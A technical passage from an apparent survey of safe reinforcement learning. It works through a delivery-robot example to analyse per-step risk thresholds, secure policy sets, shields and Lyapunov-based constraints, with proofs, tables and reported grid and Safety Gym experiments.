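As it stands, the theorem is awkward to use, because the bound depends on the policy and the designer wants to fix the threshold before any policy exists. But the total variation distance is never more than 1. With the same threshold x at every step, the danger is therefore at most x(1 + β + … + β^(T−1)), and setting this equal to c gives the preprint's corollary:

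$$x=\frac{c}{1+\beta+\dots+\beta^{T-1}}.$$

For the probability of an accident, or for undiscounted danger, the threshold is just c/T. The preprint states the corollary for the narrower set, but the proof also covers the broader one.

The corollary needs a baseline whose own risk from the start state is at most x, not just at most c. At least one first action is then within the threshold, so the start state is secure and the theorem applies. Suppose instead that the robot's trip starts with a crossing where it has a 4% chance of a crash whatever it does. Each of the nine remaining steps offers a shortcut with a 0.4% chance of a crash, which the baseline never takes. Under a 5% bound, x is 0.005. The crossing has no secure action, so the robot takes its fallback action there. Every shortcut is secure, so the robot may take all nine. If it does, its total risk is 1 − 0.96 × 0.996⁹, or about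 7.4%, which is above the 5% bound.

A designer can still use such a baseline with a smaller threshold. By the identity, the risk of any policy in the set is at most V₀(s₀) + Tx, so setting x = (c − V₀(s₀))/T keeps every policy within the bound c. The numerator is the *spare risk*, the part of the bound that the baseline doesn't use. In the crossing example, the spare risk is 1%, so the threshold is 0.001, which rules out the shortcuts.

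Other methods that give each step a risk allowance need the same care. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) use the agent's action if its threat is below the step's allowance, and otherwise let a backup policy choose. Their safety theorem requires that the allowances sum to at most the bound and that the backup policy's own risk is below it. The crossing example meets both conditions and still breaks the bound, so the allowances should sum to the spare risk instead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) avoids this problem by assuming that each run starts in a safe region that the backup policy never leaves. The backup policy's own risk is then zero, so Boole's inequality over the steps is enough to prove the bound.

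For c = 0.1, the corollary gives the following thresholds:

| Number of steps | No discounting | β = 0.99 | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.0105 | 0.0154 |
| 200 | 0.0005 | 0.00115 | 0.01 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

Episodes in the driving task that Maeda and colleagues used last 200 steps, so a threshold of 0.0005 is not an extreme case. It is hard to check by simulation because accidents are rare at that level of threat. They simulated 10,000 short paths from each of 100,000 starting states, which would produce only about five accidents per state.

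### What the constant threshold costs the robot

The delivery robot has a bound of 0.05 and ten steps, so the constant threshold is 0.005. A fast step has a threat of 0.01, which exceeds the threshold. The only policy left in the set is to go slow on every step, which earns nothing. Yet a robot that goes fast on exactly five steps has a risk of 1 − 0.99⁵, or 0.049, and earns an expected reward of 4.9.

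The rule is this strict because it allows for a departure from the baseline at all ten steps, although the robot would depart at only five. When the danger is spread evenly, very little of the bound goes unused. If a fast step carried a 0.5% chance of a crash, the same threshold would let the robot go fast throughout, at a total risk of 4.9%. The waste is greatest when the risk worth taking is concentrated in a few steps. An agent that needs to take one action with a threat of 0.04, once per trip, can't do so under a threshold of 0.005, even though the bound would allow it. Goodall and Belardinelli say that an even split over the steps is typically overly conservative.

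### Staying close to the baseline

The corollary replaces the total variation distance with 1, its largest possible value. A designer who keeps the agent closer to the baseline can use a smaller number. If the distance is at most z in every secure state after the first step, the same proof gives, for the probability of an accident,

$$x=\frac{c}{1+(T-1)z}.$$

With z = 4/9, the robot's threshold becomes 0.05/5 = 0.01, and fast is secure. The robot may go fast at the first step and with probability up to 4/9 at each of the other nine. If it goes fast with the highest allowed probability at every step, its risk is 4.9%, and it earns almost as much as a robot that goes fast at five steps fixed in advance.

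Maeda and colleagues suggest a policy that follows the baseline with probability 1 − ε and takes a random action otherwise. A learner could choose that action instead. Before each step after the first, a random draw could select the learner with probability 4/9 and the baseline otherwise. The distance from the baseline is then at most 4/9, whatever actions the learner chooses.

The designer can no longer just list the permitted actions, because the agent must also limit how often it takes them. Many learning methods don't do this naturally. A learner that always picks the action with the highest estimated value either agrees with a deterministic baseline or has a distance of 1 from it, so it gets no benefit from a smaller z without the random draw.

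The theorem allows more policies than this rule, because it only uses the average distance at each step. A robot that goes fast at the first step and at exactly four later ones has a distance of 1 at those four steps and 0 at the other five. With a threshold of 0.01, the theorem bounds its risk by 0.01 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.05. But a learner needs those four steps specified before it starts.

### Thresholds that change during the run

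One way to settle this is to choose the steps in advance. The proof never needs the thresholds to be equal. As long as the baseline's own risk is at most x₀, every policy in the set keeps the bound if

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\beta^t x_t\le c.$$

For the robot, the designer can set the threshold to 0.01 for each of the first five steps and 0 for each of the last five. The ten thresholds add up to 0.05. The robot may then go fast or slow in the first half of the trip but must go slow in the second half. Its risk is at most 4.9%, and its best policy earns 4.9 instead of 0.

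This works only if the list of secure actions depends on the step. In the preprint, an action has to meet the threshold at *every* step, so a threshold of 0 at step six would also rule out going fast at step one, and the robot would again have to go slow all the way. The proof still holds when each step has its own threshold, because it compares the action taken at a step only with that step's threshold.

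Step-by-step lists can help even when the threshold is constant, because threats usually fall as fewer steps remain. Under the coin-flipping baseline, the threat of slow falls from 0.044 at the first step to 0 at the last. With a constant threshold of 0.01, both actions are secure at the last step, but under the preprint's definition neither is, because both exceed the threshold at the first step. The added requirements are small. The agent has to track how many steps it has taken, and the designer has to store a separate list for each step.

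The designer chooses which five steps can be fast, and can put them on the last stretch of the route if speed is more useful there. But the designer has to decide before the trip, and any allowance a step leaves unused can't be used later. A robot that goes slow at step three because of traffic can't make up for it at step eight. Lyapunov functions let the allowance differ between states as well as steps, and an agent that tracks its remaining risk allowance as part of its state can keep the unused part for later steps.

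### Why longer runs need smaller thresholds

The threshold c/T falls towards zero as the number of steps T grows. A tighter proof would not avoid this, because an agent that takes a fresh risk of x at every step gets through T steps without an accident with probability (1 − x)ᵀ, which goes to zero for any fixed x above zero. A risk of 0.0005 per step leads to an accident in 9.5% of runs of 200 steps, 63% of runs of 2,000 steps and 99% of runs of 10,000 steps. Maeda and colleagues likewise note that any accident with positive probability is bound to happen at some point. If the environment keeps offering such risks, no constant threshold above zero can work for every horizon.

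A threshold that shrinks over time can keep every policy in the set within the bound, even over an unlimited run. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest the allowances 6c/(π²(t + 1)²), which add up to c, where π is the number 3.14…, not a policy. With c = 0.05, the first three are 0.030, 0.0076 and 0.0034. If each fast step carries a risk of 0.01, a delivery robot on an endless trip could go fast only at the first step. Other sequences would allow up to five fast steps, but no sequence with a finite sum can allow a risk of 0.01 forever. Eventually, the agent has to do almost exactly what the baseline would do. The baseline's own risk comes on top of the allowances, so the baseline also has to be able to run indefinitely with a risk below the bound.

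With discounting, the threshold settles at c(1 − β) instead of falling to zero, because the total excess danger over an unlimited run is the average excess threat divided by 1 − β, with later steps counting for less in the average. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) proves this discounted form of the identity by the same cancellation of intermediate terms. At β = 0.99, an average excess of 0.001 adds 0.1 to the total. This guarantee covers only discounted danger. An agent with a 0.1% risk of crashing at every step meets it, yet crashes within 2,000 steps in about 86% of runs.

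If a machine's work has no natural end, the owner can instead set a bound for each trip or shift, which keeps T small and the threshold usable.

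## What the secure policy set contains and leaves out

Some of the claims Maeda and colleagues make about the secure policy set in their 2019 preprint hold only under conditions they do not state. Below, "the secure policy set" means the narrower version, which lists secure actions separately for each step.

### A set that is never empty but may be unsafe

If the agent has finitely many actions, the secure policy set contains at least one policy, whatever the baseline and the threshold. In each state, a policy can take a secure action if there is one and the fallback action if there isn't. An agent with infinitely many actions may have no action of least threat to fall back on. For example, if a robot can drive at any speed above zero and the threat keeps falling as it slows down, no speed has the least threat.

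A non-empty set can still be unsafe. If the delivery robot starts on a slope where every action leads to a crash with probability 0.9, the set contains a policy, but every policy in it has a risk of at least 0.9. The guarantee holds only if the start state is secure, which a designer can check by comparing the least threat in that state with the threshold for the first step. If runs can begin in several states, it is enough that each is secure.

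The corollary's condition on the baseline's own risk is stronger than necessary, because the start state can be secure even when that risk exceeds the bound. Suppose the baseline tries to jump a ditch at the first step, crashing half the time, and always goes slow after that. Its risk is 50%, while the bound is 5%. Going slow at the first step still has a threat of 0, because the baseline takes over only afterwards and never encounters another ditch. The start state is therefore secure, jumping is not a secure action, and every policy in the set satisfies the bound.

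A set can also be safe without a secure start state. With the coin-flipping baseline and a threshold of 0.005, neither action is secure at the first step, since slow has a threat of 0.044 and fast 0.054. The robot must take its fallback action, slow, at this step and every step through the eighth. At the last two steps, slow is the only secure action. The set therefore contains only the policy of always going slow, which never crashes.

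When the transition probabilities are known, a designer can check whether any safe policy exists by computing the lowest risk any policy can achieve and comparing it with c. This can be much harder under other definitions of safety. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) call a policy safe if an agent stopped at a random time could still return home with at least a chosen probability, averaged over a belief about which MDP it is in. They prove that deciding whether such a policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

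### Whether the baseline belongs to its own set

A baseline whose risk is within the threshold does not always belong to the set built from it, although the preprint says it does. Suppose the robot's baseline always goes slow, and on one trip in a hundred it comes to a level crossing with the barrier down. It drives round the barrier, which ends in a crash half the time, although it could wait at no risk. The baseline's risk is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, which is exactly the robot's threshold. At the barrier, waiting has a threat of 0 and driving round has a threat of 0.5, so waiting is the only secure action. Every policy in the set therefore waits there, which excludes the baseline.

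The claim fails because the baseline's risk is an average over all possible trips, while a policy has to meet the set's conditions in every state. A low average limits how often the baseline can reach a very dangerous state. If its risk is 0.005, at most 1% of trips can reach a state from which it crashes half the time. But one such state is enough to exclude the baseline from the set.

The narrower set can also exclude a baseline because of its choices in states without a secure action. Suppose that on one trip in a hundred the robot reaches an icy patch where slow has a threat of 0.2 and fast has a threat of 0.4, and the baseline chooses each with probability 0.5. This adds only 0.003 to the baseline's risk, but the narrower set requires slow on the ice and so excludes it. The broader set would allow this random choice but would still exclude the baseline that drives round the barrier,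 because both sets require a secure action where one exists.

The claim does hold for a baseline that takes an action of least threat in every state at every step. If the state is secure, that action is within the threshold. If not, the action is the fallback, provided the designer breaks ties the same way for the baseline and the fallback. This argument doesn't depend on the baseline's own risk.

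Even this can fail under the preprint's definition, which counts an action as secure only if it meets the threshold at every step of the run. Suppose the robot can choose between a bumpy road with a threat of 0.001 and a side road that leads, after five steps, to a ford where it crashes half the time. With four steps left, the trip ends before the robot reaches the ford, so the side road has a threat of 0 and the threat-minimising baseline takes it. With ten steps left, the side road has a threat of 0.5, so the definition never counts it as secure. The baseline therefore chooses an action that isn't secure whenever it takes the side road late in the trip. Keeping a separate list of secure actions for each step removes the problem.

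A baseline can fall outside its own set. This does not make the set less safe, but it means that the best policy in the set may earn less reward than the baseline. For example, the coin-flipping robot's risk of 4.9% is within the bound. It earns about 4.9 on an average trip, while the only policy in its set at a threshold of 0.005 earns nothing.

A designer can add the baseline back to the set by also letting the agent draw its action from the baseline's probabilities in any state. By the identity for excess threats, a step taken this way adds nothing to the baseline's risk. If the threshold is the spare risk divided by the number of steps, every policy in the enlarged set still satisfies the bound. The agent must take the first action it draws, because redrawing until it got "fast" would amount to choosing the riskier action, which adds excess threat.

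### Whether a safer baseline gives a larger set

Maeda and colleagues say that the narrower set grows, as one would expect, when a designer replaces the baseline with one that lowers the threat of some actions and raises it for none. They concede that the broader set may not grow.

The broader set can shrink when the baseline becomes safer, because policies must then meet a stricter limit in states without a secure action. On the icy patch, the coin-tossing baseline has an average threat of 0.3, so a policy may go fast up to half the time. If the new baseline always goes slow there, the threats of going slow and going fast are still 0.2 and 0.4, since they depend only on what the baseline does afterwards. But the baseline's average threat drops to 0.2, so policies in the broader set can no longer go fast there at all.

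For the narrower set, the claim is half right. An action within the threshold stays there when its threat falls, so the lists of secure actions can only grow. Secure states also stay secure. The other half of the claim fails because of the fallback action.

Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and the robot reaches a junction where it can take the main road or an alley. The new baseline drives more carefully on both, and especially in the alley:

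| | Threat of main road | Threat of alley | What the set requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old baseline | 0.2 | 0.3 | Main road, as the fallback |
| New baseline | 0.15 | 0.05 | Alley, as the only secure action |

Although both threats fell, the old and new sets have no policy in common, because every policy in the old set takes the main road at this junction and every policy in the new set takes the alley. If the main road earns more reward than the alley, switching to the safer baseline can also lower the best reward available in the set. The sets would still have had no policy in common if the threats had fallen to 0.18 and 0.12, because neither action would have been secure and the fallback would have changed from the main road to the alley.

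The claim holds if every state is secure under the old baseline, because then no policy needs the fallback. This is true of the delivery robot with the always-slow baseline, since slow has a threat of 0 at every step. In other environments, an agent can enter an insecure state by chance after a secure action. This is rare when the state is very dangerous. If the threshold is 0.005, a secure action has at most a 2.5% chance of leading to a state whose least threat is 0.2, because a higher chance would put the action's own threat over the threshold. States only slightly over the threshold can be much more common.

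The preprint's advice to look for the baseline with the lowest threat is still sound. Among all baselines, that one gives the longest lists of secure actions and the most secure states. It also belongs to its own set, but that set doesn't contain all the others. In the abstract of the 2021 conference version, Maeda and colleagues mention "several useful theoretical properties" of the method without listing them, so anyone who relies on membership or growth should check the claim against the definition in use.

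### Reusing the set for another reward

The set remains safe when the reward changes, because its construction doesn't use the reward. Maeda and colleagues point out that the threat function can be reused for other problems that constrain the same quantities. If the owner of the delivery robot lowers the bound from 5% to 2%, for example, the set has to change but the threats stay the same. The constant threshold drops from 0.005 to 0.002, and the designer only has to go through the list of threats again and remove the actions that no longer qualify. New ice on the road, however, changes the transition probabilities and therefore the threats.

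A policy set reused for a new task stays safe, but it may no longer contain a useful policy. Suppose the designer set the robot's threshold to 0.01 for the first five steps and 0 for the last five, which was a good choice when every fast step earned the same reward. The owner then decides to reward speed only in the last five steps. Every policy in the set is still safe, but none goes fast in those steps, so even the best one earns nothing. Swapping the two thresholds would give a set with the same risk, and its best policy would earn 4.9. A designer who expects the reward to change may therefore want to keep the threat function and choose the thresholds again for each task.

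### The best safe policy may be missing

The delivery robot example shows how much reward the set can lose by leaving out the best safe policy. Each fast step earns 1 and has a 1% chance of a crash, so any policy's risk is one hundredth of its expected reward. Under a 5% bound, the best possible reward is therefore 5. The robot can earn this by going fast at five steps and then, if it has not crashed, going fast at a sixth with a probability of about 10%. The best policy in the set earns 0 under the constant threshold and 4.9 with five thresholds of 0.01 and five of 0.

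No choice of thresholds can recover the last 0.1, because a list specifies which actions are allowed but not how often the agent may take them. If a list contains a policy that sometimes goes fast at the sixth step, it must allow going fast there, so it also allows a robot to go fast at all six steps every time, with a risk of 5.85%. Every other policy that earns 5 has the same problem, since a robot that goes fast at no more than five different steps earns at most 4.9.

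Moldovan and Abbeel make a similar point with a small MDP in which a safe policy and an unsafe one start with the same action and pass through the same state. Under the unsafe policy, the agent then repeats a risky action until it is certain to end up somewhere it can't return from. It makes no sense to label the shared state or action safe or unsafe, because the difference lies in how many times the agent takes the risk. They conclude that safety has to be defined for policies.

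### Why no shield can allow exactly the safe policies

One might hope to do better with something more flexible than a list. A shield in the sense of Heck and colleagues can remember the whole run so far, including the probabilities with which the agent chose its earlier actions. At each step, the agent proposes probabilities for its next action, and the shield either accepts them or substitutes others. Ideally, it would have two properties:

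- Whatever policy the agent starts with, the behaviour that results is safe.
- If the agent's policy is already safe, the shield never changes anything.

Heck and colleagues prove that for every bound strictly between 0 and 1 there is an MDP in which no shield has both properties. The MDP has only five states and no loops.

Their example is a fork. In terms of the robot, suppose it leaves the depot and chance sends it down the left road or the right road, each with probability 0.5. On either road it can drive carefully, which is harmless, or recklessly, which always ends in a crash. The bound is 50%. The five states are the depot, the two roads, "crashed" and "home". Four policies never randomise:

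| On the left road | On the right road | Risk | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 0 | Yes |
| Reckless | Careful | 0.5 | Yes |
| Careful | Reckless | 0.5 | Yes |
| Reckless | Reckless | 1 | No |

Suppose the robot is on the left road and proposes to drive recklessly. If the shield refuses, it interferes with the second policy in the table, which is safe. If the shield accepts, it has to refuse recklessness on the right road to block the fourth policy, which interferes with the third policy, also safe. The shield can't distinguish these policies because the robot's behavior on the left road doesn't show how it would have driven on the right one.

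More memory would not help, because the missing information concerns a road the robot did not take. A policy's risk depends on all the ways a run could go, but a shield can observe only one of them. Heck and colleagues formalize this in a lemma: if a shield allows two policies, it also allows any policy that behaves like one of the two along each possible run. A shield that allows the second and third policies in the table therefore also allows the fourth.

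The example uses a high bound only for convenience. For a 5% bound, suppose chance sends the robot down the left road on 5% of trips, down the right road on another 5%, and straight home on the rest. Being reckless on one road gives a risk of 5%, and on both 10%, so the same argument applies. It also works for a bound above 50% if some trips end in a crash regardless of what the robot does.

The theorem leaves out a bound of 1, under which every policy is safe, and a bound of 0, under which a shield can have both properties. A policy has a risk of 0 if and only if it never takes an action that could lead to an accident even with the most cautious driving afterwards. A shield can check this one action at a time, without knowing what the agent would do elsewhere. The secure policy set does equally well if the baseline minimises threat and both the baseline's risk and the threshold are 0, because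 the set then allows everything that a zero-risk policy could do on an actual run. Safety and freedom conflict only when some risk is acceptable, because several parts of the tree of possible runs then have to share that risk.

The result is about enforcement during a run. Someone who has an agent's complete policy in advance can calculate its risk, and so can accept any policy within the bound. This is often possible for a finished policy in a small model, but a learner's policy would need a new check after every change.

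### Saturated sets

No shield can allow every safe policy and exclude every unsafe one, so Heck and colleagues settle for a weaker goal. They call a safe shield *saturated* if any shield that allows all the same policies and at least one more also allows an unsafe policy. A saturated shield may still exclude some safe policies.

At the fork with the 50% bound, for any number p between 0 and 1, the shield can let the robot be reckless with probability at most p on the left road and at most 1 − p on the right. The highest risk is then 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 for every p. If the shield raised either limit even slightly, a robot could use both limits in full and break the bound. So each p gives a saturated set, and there are infinitely many. With p = 1, the robot may always be reckless on the left road but never on the right. With p = 0.5, it may be reckless up to half the time on either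 road.

None of these sets contains another, and they can't be ranked by safety alone. Every safe policy at the fork belongs to at least one of them. A policy that is reckless with probability q on the left road and r on the right is safe if q + r is at most 1, and it then belongs to the set with p = q. The best safe policy is therefore in one of the sets, but which one depends on the reward. If recklessness earns more reward on the left road, the designer should choose p = 1.

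The designer has to make this choice before the run starts. If the designer waits until the robot is on one of the roads and then gives that road the whole allowance, the robot gets p = 1 whenever it goes left and p = 0 whenever it goes right, so it can be reckless every time, with a risk of 1. Heck and colleagues construct shields from records of an agent's choices, and for the same reason they update these shields only between runs. They prove that updating after every step can allow unsafe policies, even though each shield would be safe if the designer kept it for the whole run.

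Saturated shields exist for every MDP and every bound. The general proof uses the axiom of choice because there are infinitely many policies, so it gives no method for finding a saturated shield. For MDPs without loops, the axiom is unnecessary. Heck and colleagues also prove that the action probabilities a saturated shield allows at any point in a run have no gaps. If the robot may go fast with probability 0.2 or 0.6, it may also go fast with any probability in between.

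The same idea applies to sets that only list the permitted actions for each step. A list that permits the delivery robot to go fast at five of its ten steps has a highest risk of 4.9%. A sixth fast step would raise this to 5.85%, so no such list can be extended. There are 252 of these lists, one for each way of choosing five steps out of ten. By contrast, the set produced by the constant threshold of 0.005 could be much larger. Its only policy, always going slow, belongs to all 252 larger sets, each of which also contains 31 other policies that never randomise.

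## Distributing spare risk over states with Lyapunov functions

A list of permitted actions can't limit how often an agent takes each one, so no list contained a policy that earns the delivery robot the full reward of 5. In 2018, Chow and colleagues constrained the action probabilities directly. Their method gives every state an allowance of future danger, and a policy may use any mixture of actions whose average danger stays within it.

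### Lyapunov functions and the policies they induce

In control theory, a Lyapunov function gives each state of a system a number, much like an energy, that never increases as the system runs. Engineers use it to prove that the whole system is stable by checking one step at a time. In a constrained MDP, the number L_t(s) is the most danger the agent may expect from state s onwards after t steps. Call the *charge* of an action the probability that it causes an accident at once plus the average allowance of the next state:

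$$Q_t(s,a)=p(s,a)+\sum_{s'\ \text{safe}}P(s'\mid s,a)\,L_{t+1}(s').$$

After the last step, every allowance is 0. L is a Lyapunov function for the baseline η if it is never negative, the start state's allowance is at most c, and the baseline's average charge in every state is at most L_t(s). The *induced set* contains every policy π that also meets this last condition:

$$\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,Q_t(s,a)\le L_t(s)\quad\text{in every safe state, at every step.}$$

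Every policy π in the induced set is safe. After the last step, the remaining risk and the allowance are both 0. If the risk of π from each state at step t + 1 is at most the allowance there, then its risk from any state s at step t is at most its average charge, which is at most L_t(s). By induction, its risk from the start is at most L₀(s₀), which is at most c. Chow and colleagues prove this for runs without a fixed horizon by applying the same inequality repeatedly until the run ends, assuming that every policy ends its runs within some maximum number of steps.

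The simplest Lyapunov function is the baseline's risk. The charge of an action is then its threat, and the induced set contains the policies whose average threat does not exceed the baseline's in any state. With the always-slow baseline, this leaves the robot no freedom, so a useful set needs larger allowances.

### Turning spare risk into freedom of action

Chow and colleagues raise the allowances by adding a fictitious extra cost ε_t(s) ≥ 0 to each state. The allowance becomes the real danger plus the extra cost that the baseline would accumulate from that state onwards:

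$$L_t(s)=\varepsilon_t(s)+\sum_a\eta(a\mid s)\,Q_t(s,a).$$

Substituting this into the condition for the induced set gives

$$\sum_a\big(\pi(a\mid s)-\eta(a\mid s)\big)\,Q_t(s,a)\le\varepsilon_t(s).$$

The extra cost is therefore how much more cost a policy may incur in that state than the baseline does. The start state's allowance stays within c if the baseline's expected total extra cost over a run is at most the spare risk. The baseline always belongs to its own induced set, because the left-hand side is 0 for the baseline, but it is not guaranteed to belong to the secure policy set.

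With the always-slow baseline and an extra cost of 0.005 for each of the robot's ten steps, the allowance starts at 0.05 and falls by 0.005 with each step. At the first step, going slow has a charge of 0.045 and going fast has a charge of 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.045 = 0.05455. If the robot goes fast with probability q, its average charge is 0.045 + 0.00955q, which is within the allowance of 0.05 as long as q is at most 0.524.

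| Step | Allowance before the step | Allowance after it | Highest probability of going fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.050 | 0.045 | 0.524 |
| Fifth | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.513 |
| Tenth | 0.005 | 0 | 0.500 |

The c/T rule limits each action's risk to 0.005, which rules out going fast because that has a risk of 0.01. The Lyapunov constraint applies to the average risk over actions, so the robot may go fast about half the time. Early in the trip, it may do so slightly more than half the time because if it crashes, it also loses the allowance for the remaining steps.

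If the robot always takes the highest permitted probability, it uses exactly its allowance at every step. Its risk is 5% and it earns 5, the most that any safe policy can earn. However, only a policy that randomises can benefit. If the robot must choose its actions deterministically, this set still requires it to go slow all the way.

The choice of Lyapunov function also determines which parts of the environment get the risk. In the two-road example with a 50% bound, giving the left road an allowance of p and the right road 1 − p produces the saturated set for that p. The depot's allowance is 0.5 for every p.

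### Choosing the extra costs

Chow and colleagues choose the extra costs with a linear programme, an optimisation problem in which the objective and the limits are all weighted sums. Let N(s) be the expected number of visits that the baseline makes to state s in a run, counting the same place at different steps as different states. The programme is

$$\max_{\varepsilon\ge0}\ \sum_s\varepsilon(s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_s N(s)\,\varepsilon(s)\le c-V_0^\eta(s_0).$$

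The method maximises the sum of the extra costs because larger extra costs are expected to give a larger policy set, which is more likely to include the best policy. Oddly, the solution puts all the spare risk in the state s that the baseline visits least, because each unit of extra cost uses the least spare risk there. That state gets an extra cost of (c − V₀(s₀))/N(s), and every other state gets 0.

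Suppose the always-slow robot crosses the icy bridge by chance on one trip in a thousand. With a spare risk of 0.05, the programme gives the bridge an extra cost of 0.05/0.001 = 50, although an extra cost of 1 would be enough to allow even a certain crash. The robot may then take any action on the bridge but must go slow everywhere else. If it goes fast on the bridge, where the threat is 0.5, its total risk is 0.0005, which leaves 99% of the spare risk unused. If the baseline never visits some state, the programme has no finite solution, because extra cost in that state uses none of the spare risk.

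A larger extra cost doesn't always enlarge the set either. Suppose the robot's baseline takes the main street and a harmless lane is also available. Raising the extra cost in the lane raises the allowance there, which also raises the amount counted against turning into the lane. If the junction and the main street have no extra cost, the set then excludes the turn even though it is safe.

The practical alternative is the same extra cost in every state:

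$$\varepsilon=\frac{c-V_0^\eta(s_0)}{E_\eta[\text{number of steps in a run}]}.$$

For the robot, this gives 0.05/10 = 0.005, the value in the table. When finding the expected length takes a lot of computation, Chow and colleagues suggest dividing by the maximum length instead, which is safe but gives a smaller extra cost. If runs can last 200 steps but the baseline finishes in 50 on average, dividing by the expected length makes the extra cost four times as large as dividing by the maximum.

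A policy in the induced set can't exploit this by prolonging its runs, because a state from which the baseline needs many more steps has a larger allowance, so moving there has a larger charge. If a designer limits only the average excess threat to ε, this protection disappears, and a policy that ran for all 200 steps could use four times the spare risk. With a discount factor β and no end to the run, the expected length is 1/(1 − β) for every policy, so limiting the excess threat is enough.

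### When the set contains an optimal policy

Some choice of extra costs always makes the allowance in every state equal to the risk of an optimal policy π\*, which then belongs to the induced set. But these costs can be negative in some states, and finding them requires knowing π\*. Chow and colleagues therefore replace them with an upper limit, 2·T·d_max·d_TV(π\*, η), where d_max is the largest danger of any single state. They prove that the resulting set is safe and contains an optimal policy if, in every state,

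$$d_{TV}(\pi^*,\eta)\le\frac{1}{2T}\min\left\{\frac{c-V_0^\eta(s_0)}{T\,d_{\max}},\ \frac{T\,d_{\max}-M}{T\,d_{\max}+M}\right\}.$$

M is the largest expected danger of any policy from any state. The first term keeps the start state's allowance within the bound, and the second keeps π\* within the allowances everywhere else. When the condition holds, ordinary dynamic programming over the set solves the constrained problem.

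This condition is very strict. For the robot, with ten steps, a danger of 1 for a crash and spare risk of 0.05, the permitted distance from the baseline is 0.00025. Every optimal policy goes fast with probability at least one half at some step, so its distance is at least 2,000 times the permitted one. The set with a constant extra cost still contains an optimal policy, so a designer can conclude little when the condition fails.

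Checking the condition is also hard because it requires knowing the distance to a policy the designer hasn't found yet. Chow and colleagues acknowledge this, and their practical algorithms don't depend on it.

### Rebuilding the set in each round

Chow and colleagues' *safe policy iteration* starts from a safe baseline and repeats three steps:

1. Compute the baseline's risk and use the spare risk to set new extra costs.
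2. Compute the reward that the baseline can expect from each state.
3. In each state, find the action probabilities with the highest expected reward that the induced set allows. The resulting policy is the next baseline.

Each new policy is safe because it comes from a set induced by a safe baseline. Expected reward never falls, because that set always includes the baseline itself. Chow and colleagues also prove that the policies converge if the algorithm includes a small term to break ties, but they don't guarantee that the final policy is optimal.

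The delivery robot shows how the algorithm can get stuck. Suppose a fast step earns 1 in the first half of the trip and 2 in the second. The algorithm starts from the always-slow baseline with a constant extra cost, and its first round makes the robot go fast as often as the set allows at every step. This policy earns about 7.4 at a risk of 5%. It uses all the spare risk, so the extra costs in the next round are all 0 and the robot can't go fast more often at any step. Each later round returns the same policy, although taking most of the risk in the second half would earn about 9.9.

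Rebuilding the set lets the baseline improve, but it requires a new estimate of danger in every round, whereas a threat function is computed only once. If one estimate is too low, an unsafe policy can enter the set and become the next baseline.

### The 2018 grid experiments

Chow and colleagues tested the method on a 25-by-25 grid with known transition probabilities. The agent received a reward of 1,000 for reaching a goal on the far side and a penalty of 1 for each move, and 5% of its moves went in a random direction. Each visit to an obstacle counted as one unit of danger, and the limit was an expected total of 5 units in at most 200 steps. They varied the share of obstacles from 0 to 50% and averaged the results over 20 trials. Every method started from the least dangerous policy.

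Safe policy iteration stayed within the limit and earned a good reward at every obstacle density. A related algorithm, safe value iteration, was always safe, but its reward fell on crowded grids because of numerical problems. Lagrangian methods came close to the best reward on most grids but began to break the limit as obstacles became more common.

A simpler rule that limited each step's expected danger to 5/200, or 0.025, hardly improved on the starting policy. Under this rule, an agent could deliberately step onto an obstacle only about 2.5% of the time.

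On a 60-by-60 grid, safe policy iteration took roughly 25 minutes, with about 60 rounds of about 25 seconds each. Solving the constrained problem exactly as a single linear programme took more than two and a half hours. Current solvers are probably much faster, so these timings are mainly of historical interest.

In a second set of experiments, the agents learned without knowing the transition probabilities. Neural networks estimated the expected danger and the remaining length of the run, which together gave a constant extra cost. The agents started from random policies, and the safety proof doesn't cover unsafe starting policies. Once a Lyapunov agent had found a safe policy, its later policies stayed safe.

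### Continuous actions and an independent test

A robot that can choose any speed or steering angle has infinitely many actions, and usually infinitely many states in which the Lyapunov condition must hold. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019) proposed two approximations in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*.

One approximation updates the policy network's parameters under a linear version of the condition, averaged over sampled states. If the extra cost is constant, Constrained Policy Optimization uses the same constraint. Because of the averaging, caution in one state can offset a violation in another, so the state-by-state proof no longer applies. The other approximation adds a layer to the network that moves each proposed action the shortest distance needed to satisfy a linear version of the condition in the current state. In many of the experiments, policies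 with this layer learned faster and broke the limit less.

On four simulated tasks, both versions quickly brought danger below the limit, while a Lagrangian method hovered around it. But on a navigation task that limited the total energy of collisions, every method settled above the limit, which Chow and colleagues attribute partly to errors in the networks' estimates. They also ran one trained policy on a real robot, which drove 500 metres through an office and avoided obstacles and people.

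*Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* (Sikchi, Zhou and Held, 2021) tested the action-correcting version on 12 tasks from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot environments. Sikchi and colleagues wrote their own implementation because the original was unavailable. They also tested a simple method that maximises reward when the current policy is safe and minimises danger when it isn't. The Lyapunov method and Constrained Policy Optimization both include a similar recovery step for unsafe policies.

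On the eight tasks with a point-like robot or a car, the average share of unsafe policies during training was:

| Method | Unsafe policies |
|---|---|
| Simple recovery method | 68% |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 55% |
| Lagrangian method | 53% |
| Lyapunov method with corrected actions | 49% |
| Sikchi and colleagues' method | 6% |

Sikchi and colleagues conclude that the recovery step is enough to explain how the earlier methods perform. The gap between 49% and 68% suggests that the Lyapunov condition also contributed something. Even so, about half the policies were unsafe, although the method is meant to keep every policy safe. The other four tasks, which use a four-legged robot, are less informative because no safe method learned to do them well.

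Sikchi and colleagues' method uses the same induced set with deterministic policies. With discounting and a constant extra cost, the condition becomes a threshold ε on the excess threat of the chosen action. They add a penalty that grows without limit as the excess threat approaches ε, so the learner tends to keep a margin below it. This leaves room for errors in the estimated threat, which affected the earlier methods more in their tests.

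### Counting the danger already incurred

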